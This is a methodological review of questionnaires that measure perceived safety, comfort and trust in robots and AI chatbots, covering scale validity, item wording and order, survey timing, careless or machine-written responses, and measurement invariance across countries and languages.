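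| Dimension | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Affective states | "How nervous would you feel?" |
| Physical vulnerability | "How severely might you be injured?" |
| Ominousness | "How menacing was the robot?" |
| Cognitive readiness | "How alert would you be?" |

The dimensions correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.81, so people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. The researchers therefore chose a *bifactor model*, in which a general factor (perceived danger) influences every item and four smaller factors, one per dimension, explain what else the items in that dimension have in common. The general factor accounted for about 94% of the variance in total scores. The final scale has twelve items, three for each dimension.

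The second study tested this structure with 159 other people and four new videos. The researchers compared models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower value means a better balance between close fit and simplicity. The AIC was 5,473 for one factor, 5,176 for four factors and 5,155 for the bifactor model, which also fitted well by the usual indices (CFI 0.99, RMSEA 0.04).

The third study compared how well the new scale and Godspeed predicted people's rankings of robots. Participants watched three videos and rated each on both scales. Then 104 of them ranked the robots by danger, and another 124 ranked them by safety.

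| Ranking | AIC, perceived danger scale | AIC, Godspeed perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Least to most dangerous | 511 | 607 |
| Least to most safe | 600 | 732 |

The perceived danger scale predicted both rankings better than the Godspeed scale did, but it had two advantages. It has four times as many items, which reduces random error. Its instructions also told people to imagine being the person in the video, while the Godspeed instructions asked about "your emotional state", so someone watching at home could truthfully report feeling relaxed while a robot throws a stranger out of a chair. The rankings were also opinions about the same videos, so they don't show whether the scale predicts behaviour such as avoiding a robot.

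Godspeed's alpha was 0.82 and 0.71 in the two parts of this study. These values are higher than in most of the studies above, probably because the researchers chose videos that differed widely in danger. The two scales correlated at about −0.7, or roughly −0.8 after correction for measurement error. This suggests that perceived danger and perceived safety are close to opposites, though they may not be exact ones.

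In the fourth study, 21 people watched a real four-legged robot fetch a screwdriver, walk towards them and drop it about a metre away. The mean score on the six-point scale was 2.09 when the robot walked at 0.5 metres per second and 2.37 at 2 metres per second (p = 0.02). Participants knew about the robot's safeguards, which helps explain the low scores. The general factor accounted for only 67% of the variance in total scores here, although the sample was very small.

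Molan and colleagues suggest that researchers can also use each dimension separately. The video studies give little reason to do so, because the general factor dominated the answers. Separate scores may be more informative when the respondents work with real robots, because they can be alert without being afraid.

### Two other measures for robots

Kamide, Mae and colleagues (2012) based the questionnaire in *New measurement of psychological safety for humanoid* on ordinary people's ideas about safety. They showed films of 11 humanoid robots to 919 people in Japan, who described in their own words how safe each robot seemed. Five psychologists sorted the descriptions into categories and used them to write the questionnaire, which another 2,624 people completed. Factor analysis produced six factors: performance, humanness, acceptance, harmlessness, toughness and agency.

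Only harmlessness is plainly about safety. Good performance may make people feel safe, and feeling safe may lead them to accept the robot, so a total score would mix the feeling with its causes and effects. The HRI Scale Database's *Psychological Safety Scale* page gives the original publication a rating of 54%. According to the page, the paper neither defines psychological safety nor tests the questionnaire's validity, and the scale is only for humanoid robots.

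The discomfort score of RoSAS, an alternative to Godspeed, uses the words "scary", "strange", "awkward", "dangerous", "awful" and "aggressive". According to the HRI Scale Database, the developers of RoSAS do not explicitly define discomfort. The score is more internally consistent than Godspeed's perceived safety, with an alpha of 0.79 in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. But it combines awkwardness with danger, although an awkward robot may be harmless. All six words also describe the robot, so participants cannot report their own feelings. Oliveira and colleagues dropped "awkward" and "awful" from their Portuguese version. When 85 of their participants answered again about two weeks later, the two sets of discomfort scores correlated at only 0.61.

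### Comfort, safety, anxiety, liking and acceptance

Studies often use "perceived safety", "comfort", "anxiety", "liking" and "acceptance" interchangeably, but survey items can measure them separately. In the table below, the perceived safety and comfort items come from *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021). The anxiety item comes from the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, the liking item from Godspeed, and the acceptance item from *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026).

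| Notion | Survey item | How it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | "Threatening–safe" | A user thinks a chatbot is safe but finds it tiring |
| Comfort | "Interacting with the robot is uncomfortable for me" (reversed) | A user is at ease with an app that she suspects of selling her data |
| Low anxiety | "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot" (reversed) | A user is calm because he has not thought about the risks |
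| Liking | "Dislike–like" | A user enjoys a chatbot's jokes but would not ask it about medicines |
| Acceptance | "I would be willing to use this AI chatbot" | A user worries about errors but cannot afford a doctor |

People's answers about comfort and perceived safety overlap. Akalin and colleagues had 27 people play a quiz with a humanoid robot that behaved differently in each of five rounds. When a participant's comfort changed between rounds, perceived safety usually changed with it (a correlation of 0.78). Part of this overlap comes from the questionnaires, because the perceived safety questionnaire includes the pair uncomfortable–comfortable.

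Participants also rated the robot as less safe when it misunderstood them than when it suddenly approached them. In one round, the robot froze, then woke up and moved to within about 60 centimetres of the participant while making an alarming noise. The researchers intended this to reduce perceived safety, but the mean was 3.54 out of 5, not significantly lower than the 3.70 in the normal round. The mean fell to 2.90 when the robot stopped understanding speech and marked correct answers as wrong. One likely reason is that the perceived safety questionnaire also includes the items unreliable–reliable and lack of control–in control, so a malfunction can lower the score without making anyone feel threatened.

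Perceived safety also correlated at −0.56 with neuroticism, a personality trait defined as the tendency to experience negative emotions. If a company lets people choose between two assistants and then compares their comfort, any difference may reflect the personalities of the people who chose each assistant. Assigning people to the assistants at random avoids this problem.

### Chatbots that give medical or personal advice

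A chatbot cannot injure anyone through physical contact, so "How likely was the robot to cause pain?" is a poor question about it. It can give wrong information, expose private data or make people dependent on it, for instance by replacing a doctor or a friend. A user's mood is a particularly bad guide to these harms. In an invented example, Leila and Tom both ask a chatbot about chest pain. It wrongly tells Leila that she has heartburn, and correctly tells Tom to call an ambulance. Leila relaxes and Tom becomes anxious, so the dangerous answer would get the better safety score on the Godspeed scale.

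Recent questionnaires include more relevant questions. Beets and colleagues had 1,388 Dutch adults imagine using a chatbot for a health condition, such as anaemia or an eating disorder. Participants rated ten risks, including that the chatbot "could leak private information", and how likely they would be to share their medical data. The risk score had an alpha of about 0.87, and the researchers also ran a factor analysis and tested measurement invariance. People who saw greater risks said they were less willing to use the chatbot or tell it about themselves, but the researchers did not observe what people actually did.

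Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who had used AI for emotional support. Their questionnaire scores privacy and trust separately, but the two scores had an estimated correlation of 0.82 after adjustment for measurement error, just below the researchers' upper limit of 0.85 for separate constructs. People who share intimate feelings with a chatbot may hardly distinguish trusting it from believing that it will keep their conversations private.

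The researchers report that they explored the questionnaire's structure in half the sample and confirmed it in the other half. However, the published chi-square value gives the reported RMSEA of 0.048 only if the analysis included all 1,343 people. With only the 672 people in the second half, the RMSEA would be about 0.068. The confirmation therefore seems to have reused the answers that suggested the structure, which makes it weaker evidence for that structure.

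The survey also shows why acceptance is a poor measure of whether people feel safe. Among people without a college degree, how often they said they used AI for emotional support was strongly related to perceived benefits but not significantly related to trust. Some people may use a chatbot because it is free and available at night, whether or not they feel safe with it.

Other instruments cover only part of the problem:

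- *Talk2AI* (2026) uses a trust scale with an item on feeling at ease with language models and freely sharing ideas with them. This item mixes comfort with trust, and someone who is at ease but keeps her ideas to herself can't answer it clearly.
- *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, a study of the World Health Organization's health chatbot, has three risk items with an alpha of 0.80. Two concern personal information and the third concerns risk in general, so none asks specifically about wrong health advice.
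- *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* covers both privacy and overreliance. Researchers from several fields reviewed the items and a small group of students checked the wording. This supports content validity, but cannot show that people with high overreliance scores become dependent.

Weak validation is common in this field. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a review of research on chatbots for mental wellbeing, which found that studies gave no validity evidence for more than half of their survey instruments.

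### What a high comfort score can support

A high comfort score is evidence that people felt at ease with a particular system in a particular situation. A company that randomly assigns people to two versions of a chatbot can also learn which version puts them more at ease. This is useful because, for example, patients who feel uneasy may avoid a service that would help them.

A perceived-safety score is not evidence that the system is safe, and greater comfort can increase the danger. Molan and colleagues point to research in which new drivers who had learned to control skids crashed more often, possibly because they felt safer and took more risks. Similarly, if a chatbot protects data badly, a design that makes people comfortable enough to tell it more could expose more of their private information.

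Researchers have to examine a chatbot itself to find out whether it is safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) sent the same prewritten messages to three OpenAI models in 14 scenarios, including panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend, and rated each reply on six dimensions of "psychological safety". Kamide and colleagues used the same term for people's impressions of robots, so readers need to check whether a study of "psychological safety" rated a system's behaviour or asked people how they felt.

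A company needs to measure both how comfortable users feel with its AI and how safe the AI actually is. Suppose it gives its medical chatbot a gentler tone. Users' comfort rises from 4.1 to 4.8 out of 7, but the share of emergencies that the chatbot fails to recognise rises from 2% to 5%. The comfort score alone would make the new version look like an improvement, even though it is more dangerous.

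## Keeping the questionnaire intact in use

The evidence for a questionnaire comes from studies that used a specific wording and item order with specific people at a specific moment. Researchers who change any of these can no longer fully rely on that evidence. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers on people making decisions with AI advice. In 19 of the 32 papers that used a questionnaire with several items, researchers had modified the questionnaire. Eight of those 19 papers don't explain what changed, and none reports testing the modified version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025), which covers only the Jian scale, also warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering parts of it.

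### Changing the wording

Some wording changes are riskier than others. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used the Jian scale after an experiment with software that gave advice. They replaced "the system" with "the automated decision aid" in all twelve items, which tells participants what to rate and leaves the rest of each statement almost unchanged. A company that changed "The system is dependable" to "The assistant's explanations are dependable" would alter the item's meaning much more, because users can find the explanations dependable and the answers poor.

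New response options can also change what an item means. The Jian scale runs from "not at all" to "extremely", so someone who thinks an assistant is slightly deceptive might choose 2. If researchers relabel the options to run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the same person might choose 6, because she agrees that the assistant is deceptive.

According to Vereschak and colleagues, the change researchers most often make to a questionnaire is to shorten it. The effect depends on which items they remove. Researchers have good reasons to drop the Jian scale's familiarity item, but if they drop its five distrust items, they are left with only a trust score, which they should not compare with totals from other studies. Researchers who keep whichever items correlate best in their own data will get an inflated alpha, since some of those correlations are high by chance.

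The name given to a system also affects how people rate it. When 397 English-speaking adults each rated one of ten terms for decision-making software, "computer" scored 4.34 out of 5 for familiarity and "artificial intelligence" scored 2.98. "Artificial intelligence" seemed more human-like (2.39, against 1.65 for "computer"). Another 533 people read about a system that either evaluated a call-centre employee or assigned maintenance work to a factory employee, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Within each task, the descriptions differed only in the term used for the system.

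| Name of the system | Trust when it evaluates an employee | Trust when it assigns work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 2.46 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 2.62 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 2.09 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 2.10 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 1.67 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 0.93 |

Each mean comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the contrast between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" is large, and it shows that using the same words in every group is not a complete safeguard. A researcher comparing the two tasks would find a difference of 2.5 points with one name and 0.9 with the other.

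Whether a study replicates an earlier one can also depend on what the questionnaire calls the system. When the task was assigning work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a human manager, but their trust in a "computer program" and in a manager did not differ significantly.

These trust ratings came from a single question. The same participants also answered seven questions about whether the decision procedure was just, and the name did not significantly affect the average of those answers. Effects on individual items may cancel out in a longer questionnaire, or people may care less about the name when they judge a procedure.

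The name given to an AI adviser also affects behaviour. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, randomly assigned 568 people to different names for an AI adviser and measured how far they moved from their own first estimate towards its advice. People followed an "algorithm" more than a "chatbot", both when predicting stock prices and when judging romantic attraction. The name therefore seems to change how people regard the adviser, not just how they fill in a questionnaire. A company that plans to launch a "chatbot" should use that word in its tests.

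Researchers who need to reword several items can give the original version to a random half of the participants and the new version to the other half. They should then check that the two halves have similar factor loadings as well as similar means, since two versions can produce the same average while measuring different things.

### The order of the items

The Jian scale starts with its five distrust items, so participants consider whether a system is deceptive, underhanded or harmful before they say whether they are confident in it. Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the scale in its original form skews towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used it unaltered, so this bias may affect many published scores.

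The order could produce such a skew. Someone who has just rejected five negative statements about ordinary software may rate it well on the next seven items to stay consistent. But the five distrust items could also make people wary and lower their ratings. The wording could also explain the skew, regardless of order. Few people call software "extremely" deceptive, even when it works badly, so reversed distrust ratings tend to be high. This may be why reversed distrust was higher than trust in the study by Scharowski and colleagues, even for systems that failed.

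The studies by Scharowski and colleagues and by McGrath and colleagues cannot show whether item order affects ratings, because they compared good and bad systems rather than different versions of the questionnaire. A direct replication would have everyone rate the same system, after randomly assigning people to see the items in the original order, with the trust items first, or in a mixed order.

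A positive skew distorts absolute scores more than comparisons. If it adds 0.4 points to every score, the company's rise from 4.6 to 5.2 is still a rise of 0.6. But the company could not conclude from a score of 5.2 that its users trust the assistant a lot, or compare that score with one from a study that used a different order. A strong skew can also hide improvements, because people who give the top rating cannot give a higher one.

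Researchers who want to compare their results with older ones should keep the original item order. For comparisons within a new study, shuffling the items separately for each participant is better because it spreads any order effect evenly across the items.

### One question or many

Many researchers measure trust with a single question. Vereschak and colleagues counted 24 such cases. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared a single question with two validated questionnaires, including the MDMT, in a COVID-19 triage scenario. All three were equally sensitive to changes in trust. The paper's conclusion about single questions covers only situations with distinct breaks in trust.

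Suppose that seven trust items measure the same thing and correlate at 0.7 with one another. One item then has a reliability of 0.70, and the average of all seven has a reliability of 0.94. Random error makes group differences harder to detect, and the number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to reliability. A study with one item therefore needs about a third more people than a study with seven (0.94 / 0.70 ≈ 1.34). After an obvious failure, trust drops so much that both studies will probably detect it. The extra participants matter when the effect is small, such as that of a slightly clearer explanation.

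The loss of precision is greater for individual users. If answers to each item have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical random error is about 0.8 points for one item and 0.3 for the average of seven. A company that wants to identify employees who trust its assistant too little should therefore not rely on a single item.

A single question also gives researchers no way to check what it measures. They cannot compute alpha, run a factor analysis or see that someone both trusts and distrusts the system. The three-item S-TIAS at least lets them compute alpha.

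### When to ask, and how often

In the review by Vereschak and colleagues, 55 studies used questionnaires or single questions. In 22 of them, participants rated their trust only after using the system. In five, participants answered the same questions before and after use, and in 13 they answered questions after every decision.

A trust rating taken at the end doesn't show how trust changed during use. For example, two employees might both rate their trust in an assistant at 60 out of 100 after a week. One employee's rating may have risen each day from 30, while the other's fell from 90 when the assistant made a serious error on Friday. The first might then use the assistant more the next week, and the second might avoid it. Vereschak and colleagues add that a mistake near the end can lower the final rating too much because people remember it best, and that the effect of an early mistake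 is unlikely to fade.

Yang and colleagues followed trust much more closely. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from a decision aid and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct, then rated their trust in the aid by marking a point on a line. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

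Wrong recommendations changed trust more than correct ones did. Trust fell further after a wrong recommendation if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and it rose more after a correct recommendation if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. A single rating at the end would have combined these changes, so it could not have shown that people partly judged the aid by their own success.

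Driving studies face a similar problem, because a driver whose trust collapsed and recovered could give the same final rating as one whose trust never changed. In *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), participants rated their trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. In the first experiment, the car asked everyone to take over the driving, and some participants also experienced a malfunction.

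Frequent questions, however, take time and may change how people behave. In the memory experiment, the 40 trials took participants in the laboratory about nine minutes, or 13 seconds each, including the ratings. If the twelve-item Jian scale took one minute, using it after every trial would add 40 minutes. McGrath and colleagues warn that a long questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence it. People who expect a trust question may check the advice more carefully than usual. They may also repeat their last answer to save effort or appear consistent.

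Researchers can test whether repeated trust questions affect participants by having a random group rate their trust only at the end. If this group follows the AI's advice as often as the others and gives similar final ratings, the repeated questions probably had little effect. In a long task, asking after each block of decisions is often a good compromise between asking after every decision and asking only at the end. Researchers should also ask after events that they expect to change trust, such as an error, and at comparable moments when nothing has gone wrong. Otherwise, participants can infer from the question that something important has happened.

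### Judging a story or using a system

Written scenarios and videos make it easy to show every participant the same success or failure. They also let researchers study events too dangerous to stage, such as a self-driving car that fails to stop for a pedestrian. But people who read about or watch a system judge it under different conditions from people who use it.

**Participants have less at stake.** In one of the scenario studies by McGrath and colleagues, participants earned £1.10 for about ten minutes, whether or not the imagined AI chose them a good phone plan. A pilot study confirmed that people saw some risk in the scenarios, but they were not exposed to that risk themselves.

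Experiments with working systems often have the same weakness. Vereschak and colleagues found that only 20 of 65 quantitative studies gave participants real incentives, such as a bonus for good decisions or a delay after bad ones. Far more studies used virtual consequences, such as lost points or a simulated accident, which participants may not take seriously. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Yang and colleagues paid $10 plus a performance bonus of $1 to $5. The risk was small, but participants could lose money by following bad advice.

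Participants in a scenario study learn about errors from the text, such as a vignette in which the recommended phone plan has poor reception. A real customer might not notice the poor reception for weeks, or might blame her phone. Scenario studies therefore measure how people react to errors they know about, whereas trust in a real assistant also depends on whether people discover its errors. Experiments rarely delay feedback. In the review by Vereschak and colleagues, only six studies gave it after a block of decisions or later.

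In the memory experiment, trust depended partly on whether people had found the right answer before they saw the advice. Participants who only read about a decision don't test their own ability, so they have no answer to compare with the AI's.

A company can use scenarios to choose between early designs and to find out which kinds of failure worry people most. Before drawing conclusions about how much customers trust the finished assistant, it should ask people who have used the assistant for tasks that matter to them.

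### Careless, agreeable and machine-written answers

Online studies usually include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In the experiment on employee evaluation and work assignment, the researchers excluded 24 of the 722 original participants because they could not recall the name of the system they had read about. Another 76 failed an attention check, bringing the total to 14% of the sample. If 14% of the people in the company's study answered at random, a true difference of 0.6 points would show up as about 0.52.

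Some careless participants choose the same number for every item. They are hard to spot from the Jian scale's overall score, because reversing five of the twelve items pulls their averages towards the middle. Someone who answers 1 throughout scores 3.5, and someone who answers 7 throughout scores 4.5. Separate averages for trust and distrust reveal the pattern. Identical answers don't prove carelessness, though, so researchers should also look for other signs, such as an implausibly short completion time, and set their exclusion rules before they see the results.

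Attentive participants can still agree with statements too readily. Posten (2022), in *Who's a yea-sayer?*, found that people who habitually trust others also tend to agree with questionnaire statements about quite different subjects. They were also more likely to agree to give other people money and to keep a suggested default option. This tendency can inflate the correlation between two trust questionnaires, because trusting people agree with the items in both. But if researchers exclude everyone who agrees a lot, they may remove many of the most trusting people.

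Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. The Jian scale's original instructions make that answer easier to guess because they introduce the items as statements "for evaluating trust between people and automation", as *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* shows. A user who has just seen an assistant's new explanations can guess that the company hopes for higher trust, especially if they rate the assistant both with and without explanations. Politeness may raise the scores further if the developers are in the room. Researchers can reduce the problem by showing each person only one version, describing the study in neutral terms and keeping the answers anonymous.

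A participant can have a language model fill in the whole survey. A capable model can follow the instruction in an attention check and give consistent answers, so neither a passed check nor a high Cronbach's alpha shows that a person answered. Software that looks for machine-written text is of little use when the answers are twelve numerical ratings.

Such answers can bias a result in either direction. Suppose explanations raise people's trust by 0.6 points and a model writes 10% of the answers. If the model gives the same ratings with and without explanations, the measured difference shrinks to 0.54. If it infers the study's purpose and rates the version with explanations 2 points higher, the difference grows to 0.74 (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2).

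Researchers can record whether participants paste text or finish in an implausible time, and ask a few open questions about their experience. These checks will miss a model that controls the browser and imitates a person's timing. It is safer to recruit people whose identity the researchers can confirm, or to run part of the study in person and compare the results. A company that surveys its own users can also confirm from its records that each respondent has used the assistant.

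### Checklist

| Decision | Keep fixed | Re-test after a change | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Items, response options and the name of the system | Means and factor structure, against the original in a random half of the sample | Every item as participants saw it |
| Order | The same method of ordering in every group | Scores in the old and new order | Original, changed or shuffled order |
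| Length | The same items at every measurement | Reliability, and agreement with the full scale | Items removed, and the reason |
| Timing | The same moments in every group | Behaviour and final ratings, against people asked only once | When and how often participants answered |
| Setting | The same task, stakes and introduction | Scenario results, with people who use the real system | What participants did and what they could lose |
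| Respondents | Recruitment and exclusion rules | Results with and without the excluded answers | Exclusions in each group, and checks for machine-written answers |

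## Comparing scores across countries, languages and groups

Suppose the company from the opening example launches its assistant in a second country and translates the questionnaire. Users there average 4.8 for trust, compared with 4.6 at home. The new users may trust the assistant more, but the translation may also have changed the questions slightly, or the new users may be used to choosing higher numbers in surveys. Comparing the two averages makes sense only if the questionnaire has *measurement invariance*, meaning that people with the same level of trust give the same answers on average, regardless of group.

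*Validation and Measurement Invariance of the Leuven Obsessional Intrusions Inventory*, a study of a clinical questionnaire in two cultures, points out that a scale can be reliable and valid in both cultures and still not measure the same thing in each.

### How an answer depends on trust

Psychometricians describe a person's answer to an item with a simple equation:

x = τ + λη + ε

- x is the answer, such as 5 on a 7-point scale.
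- η (eta) is the person's trust, which researchers cannot observe. They usually set the average of one group to 0.
- τ (tau), the intercept, is the answer they expect from someone whose trust is 0.
- λ (lambda), the loading, is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when trust rises by one unit.
- ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer, including random error.

If "The system is dependable" has an intercept (τ) of 4.5 and a loading (λ) of 1.2, a user whose trust (η) is one unit above average should answer 5.7. If she picks 5, her error (ε) is −0.7. Invariance means that τ and λ are the same in every group, so groups with different average answers must differ in average trust.

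In an invented example, users in countries A and B trust an AI assistant equally, but the translation used in B makes 3 of the questionnaire's 12 items easier to agree with, which raises answers to those items by 0.8 points. The average score in B is then 3 × 0.8 / 12 = 0.2 points higher, with no difference in trust. A large sample makes the mistake more convincing, because with 500 users per country and a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Alpha doesn't reveal the problem either, because adding 0.8 to everyone's answers to those three items in B leaves the correlations between items unchanged.

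The company can still compare changes in scores between the two countries. If explanations raise the average from 4.6 to 5.2 in A and from 4.8 to 5.4 in B, the extra 0.2 points are in both of B's scores, so they don't affect its 0.6-point increase. The company can say that explanations worked equally well in both countries, but not that users in B trust the assistant more.

### The steps of an invariance test

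| Step | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the items that belong to each | Whether the same scoring makes sense, such as separate scores for trust and distrust |
| Metric | The loadings (λ) as well | Differences within groups and relations with other variables, such as the effect of explanations |
| Scalar | The intercepts (τ) as well | Average levels of trust |

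If metric invariance fails, even the effect of explanations is hard to compare. Suppose explanations raise trust by half a unit in both countries, but the items have loadings of 1.2 in A and 0.4 in B. The average rises by 0.6 points in A and by 0.2 in B, and the company might wrongly conclude that they hardly help in B. Some researchers add a fourth step, strict invariance, which requires the same amount of error in every group.

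Researchers test the steps by fitting a confirmatory factor model to all groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then require equal loadings, then equal intercepts. Each requirement makes the model fit a little worse. By a common rule of thumb, a step passes if the CFI, a widely used fit index, falls by no more than 0.01.

This rule comes from simulations with two groups, and it can miss a serious problem in one country when a study covers many. Suppose only one country has the faulty translation, all samples are equally large, and the items have a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlate at 0.6. With two countries, requiring equal intercepts lowers the CFI by about 0.05, which clearly fails the test. With twenty, the CFI falls by less than 0.01 because the other nineteen fit well, so the scale passes even though one country's average is still 0.2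 points too high.

Researchers also cannot use the rule to work out how many points of a difference come from the questionnaire. If a study publishes the average for each item, readers can learn more by comparing the groups item by item. A real difference in trust should appear in all the items, roughly in proportion to their loadings, whereas a faulty translation affects only some of them.

### A nine-country test with military AI

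One recent survey illustrates the steps, although it measured support for military AI, not trust. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Finland and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers tested a one-factor model and a model that separates lethal from non-lethal uses.

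| Step | CFI, one factor | CFI, two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Metric | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Scalar | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| Strict | 0.940 | 0.958 |

Metric invariance held for both the one-factor and two-factor models. Requiring equal intercepts across countries lowered the CFI by 0.015 with one factor, which fails the test, and by 0.009 with two, which just passes. The two factors correlate at 0.96, so whether the data pass depends on a choice between two nearly identical models. Jungherr and colleagues call the two-factor result borderline and advise caution with country averages. Their main analyses concern relations between attitudes within countries, for which metric invariance is enough.

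The item averages suggest why one factor was not enough. Spanish participants rated the analysis of satellite images only 0.22 points higher than British participants, but the fully autonomous weapon 0.98 points higher. A general difference in support would have produced more similar gaps. British participants seem to object especially to machines that kill without human control, which is a real difference of opinion rather than a fault of the questionnaire. Failed scalar invariance can therefore be a finding in itself, and a single average per country would hide it.

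An invariance test also does not account for people who do not answer. In France, 28.5% of participants chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Across the survey, people who gave no ratings tended to see fewer benefits in AI. The French average probably leaves out many sceptics, so it may be too high relative to the Chinese average.

### Tests of trust in AI

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* is one of the few studies that have tested a trust-in-AI scale directly across countries. It developed the Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS) with participants in China and the United States. The scale has four scores: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The factor structure and loadings were the same in both countries, but only some of the intercepts were. Researchers can therefore use the scale to study whether, say,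 frequent users trust AI more in both countries, but they should not simply compare the Chinese and American averages.

A test in three Arab countries had a more favourable result. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making* (Ashour, Alazmi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,023 people aged 18 to 35 in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers defined trust as a judgement that AI systems are reliable, dependable and trustworthy. They report metric and "practical scalar" invariance, and think this justifies comparing averages cautiously. This was probably an easier test than comparing, for example, all adults in Egypt with all adults in Japan, because Arabic is the official language of all three countries and the researchers deliberately recruited young people who use digital technology a lot. Ashour and colleagues also observe that studies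 covering several countries rarely check whether their questionnaires are equivalent across them.

### What translation can and cannot preserve

Researchers usually check a translated questionnaire by *back-translation*. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back, and the team compares the result with the original. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* describes a careful form of this process for the Jian scale. Two psychology researchers translated the items independently and agreed on one version, a bilingual psychologist translated it back into English, and ten other people pointed out unclear items.

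Back-translation catches plain errors but misses subtler ones. For example, Chinese has different words for the integrity of a data file and the integrity of an honest person, but either can come back into English as "integrity". A translator could choose the wrong word for the Jian item "The system has integrity" and the translation would still pass the check. Asking a few people to explain each item in their own words is a better way to find such problems.

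Even professional surveys contain small shifts in meaning between language versions. One item in the English version of the military survey is about AI systems that suggest "attack options". In the Italian version, the systems suggest targets to attack, which is more specific and perhaps more alarming. If Italians rated this item lower than their general support for military AI would predict, the wording could be the reason.

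Researchers developed a Chinese version of the Jian scale, exploring its structure with 310 adults and testing it with 508 others. They found the same two factors as researchers in the United States. This suggests that scoring the two factors separately makes sense in both languages, but it does not establish equal loadings or intercepts, because the study had no English-speaking group. The developers hope the scale will help researchers compare cultures, but for now it is better suited to comparing groups of Chinese speakers. The scale correlated only weakly (0.22) with a questionnaire on trust in other people, so that questionnaire cannot replace it.

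Sometimes a translated item no longer measures what the scale is meant to measure. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, translated the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale into Japanese and tested it with 3,689 people. The scale measures positive and negative attitudes to AI, not trust, although positive attitudes correlated at 0.62 with a Japanese measure of trust in AI. The item "Organizations use AI unethically" had a loading of only 0.17, so the researchers removed it. They suggest the answers may have reflected how much people trust institutions in general, which differs between Japan and English-speaking countries.

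Removing the item and allowing some similar items to correlate raised the CFI from 0.884 to 0.943. But the Japanese scale now has 19 items instead of the original 20, so researchers who compare the two should leave the same item out of the English scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that their version achieves cultural and linguistic equivalence, but they did not run a multi-group test, so their data do not fully support this conclusion.

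For the Chinese survey in *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026), interviewers visited more than 10,000 people at home. The six-item questionnaire measured the propensity to trust automated technology in general, not trust in one system. Two items were meant to measure belief in the technology's competence. One asked about it directly, while the other was negatively worded, asking about wariness, and was reverse-scored. The two items correlated at only 0.13, which gives a two-item score an alpha of about 0.23, and the researchers dropped the wariness item. Culture may not be the cause, since wariness and confidence are not simple opposites in American data on the Jian scale either.

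### When a scale is reliable in only one country

Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, compared 289 people in China with 288 in the United States. They measured trust in AI with one rating for AI with a physical body, such as a robot, and one for AI without, such as a chatbot. Because each measure was a single item, invariance can't be tested. The study also used several longer scales to explain the ratings, and some were much less reliable in the American sample.

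| Scale | Alpha, China | Alpha, United States |
|---|---|---|
| General propensity to trust | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Belief that people in society are honest | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Trust in ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Willingness to take social risks | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | 0.74 | 0.83 |

In the American sample, the four items on propensity to trust hardly form a scale. Their alpha of 0.26 implies an average correlation of only about 0.08, compared with about 0.39 for the same items in China. Two bilingual researchers translated the materials with the help of ChatGPT and checked them by back-translation. However, the propensity items already existed in English, so translation alone is unlikely to explain why they correlated so weakly in the American sample.

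Zhang and colleagues found that propensity to trust helped explain trust in AI with a body in China but not in the United States. They suggest that Chinese participants judge such AI more as they would judge a person, while Americans see it as a tool. Unequal reliability could produce the same pattern. If the true correlation between propensity and trust in AI were 0.20 in both countries, random error would reduce it to 0.20 × √0.72 ≈ 0.17 in China and 0.20 × √0.26 ≈ 0.10 in the United States. With almost 290 people per country, only the Chinese correlation would be statistically significant.

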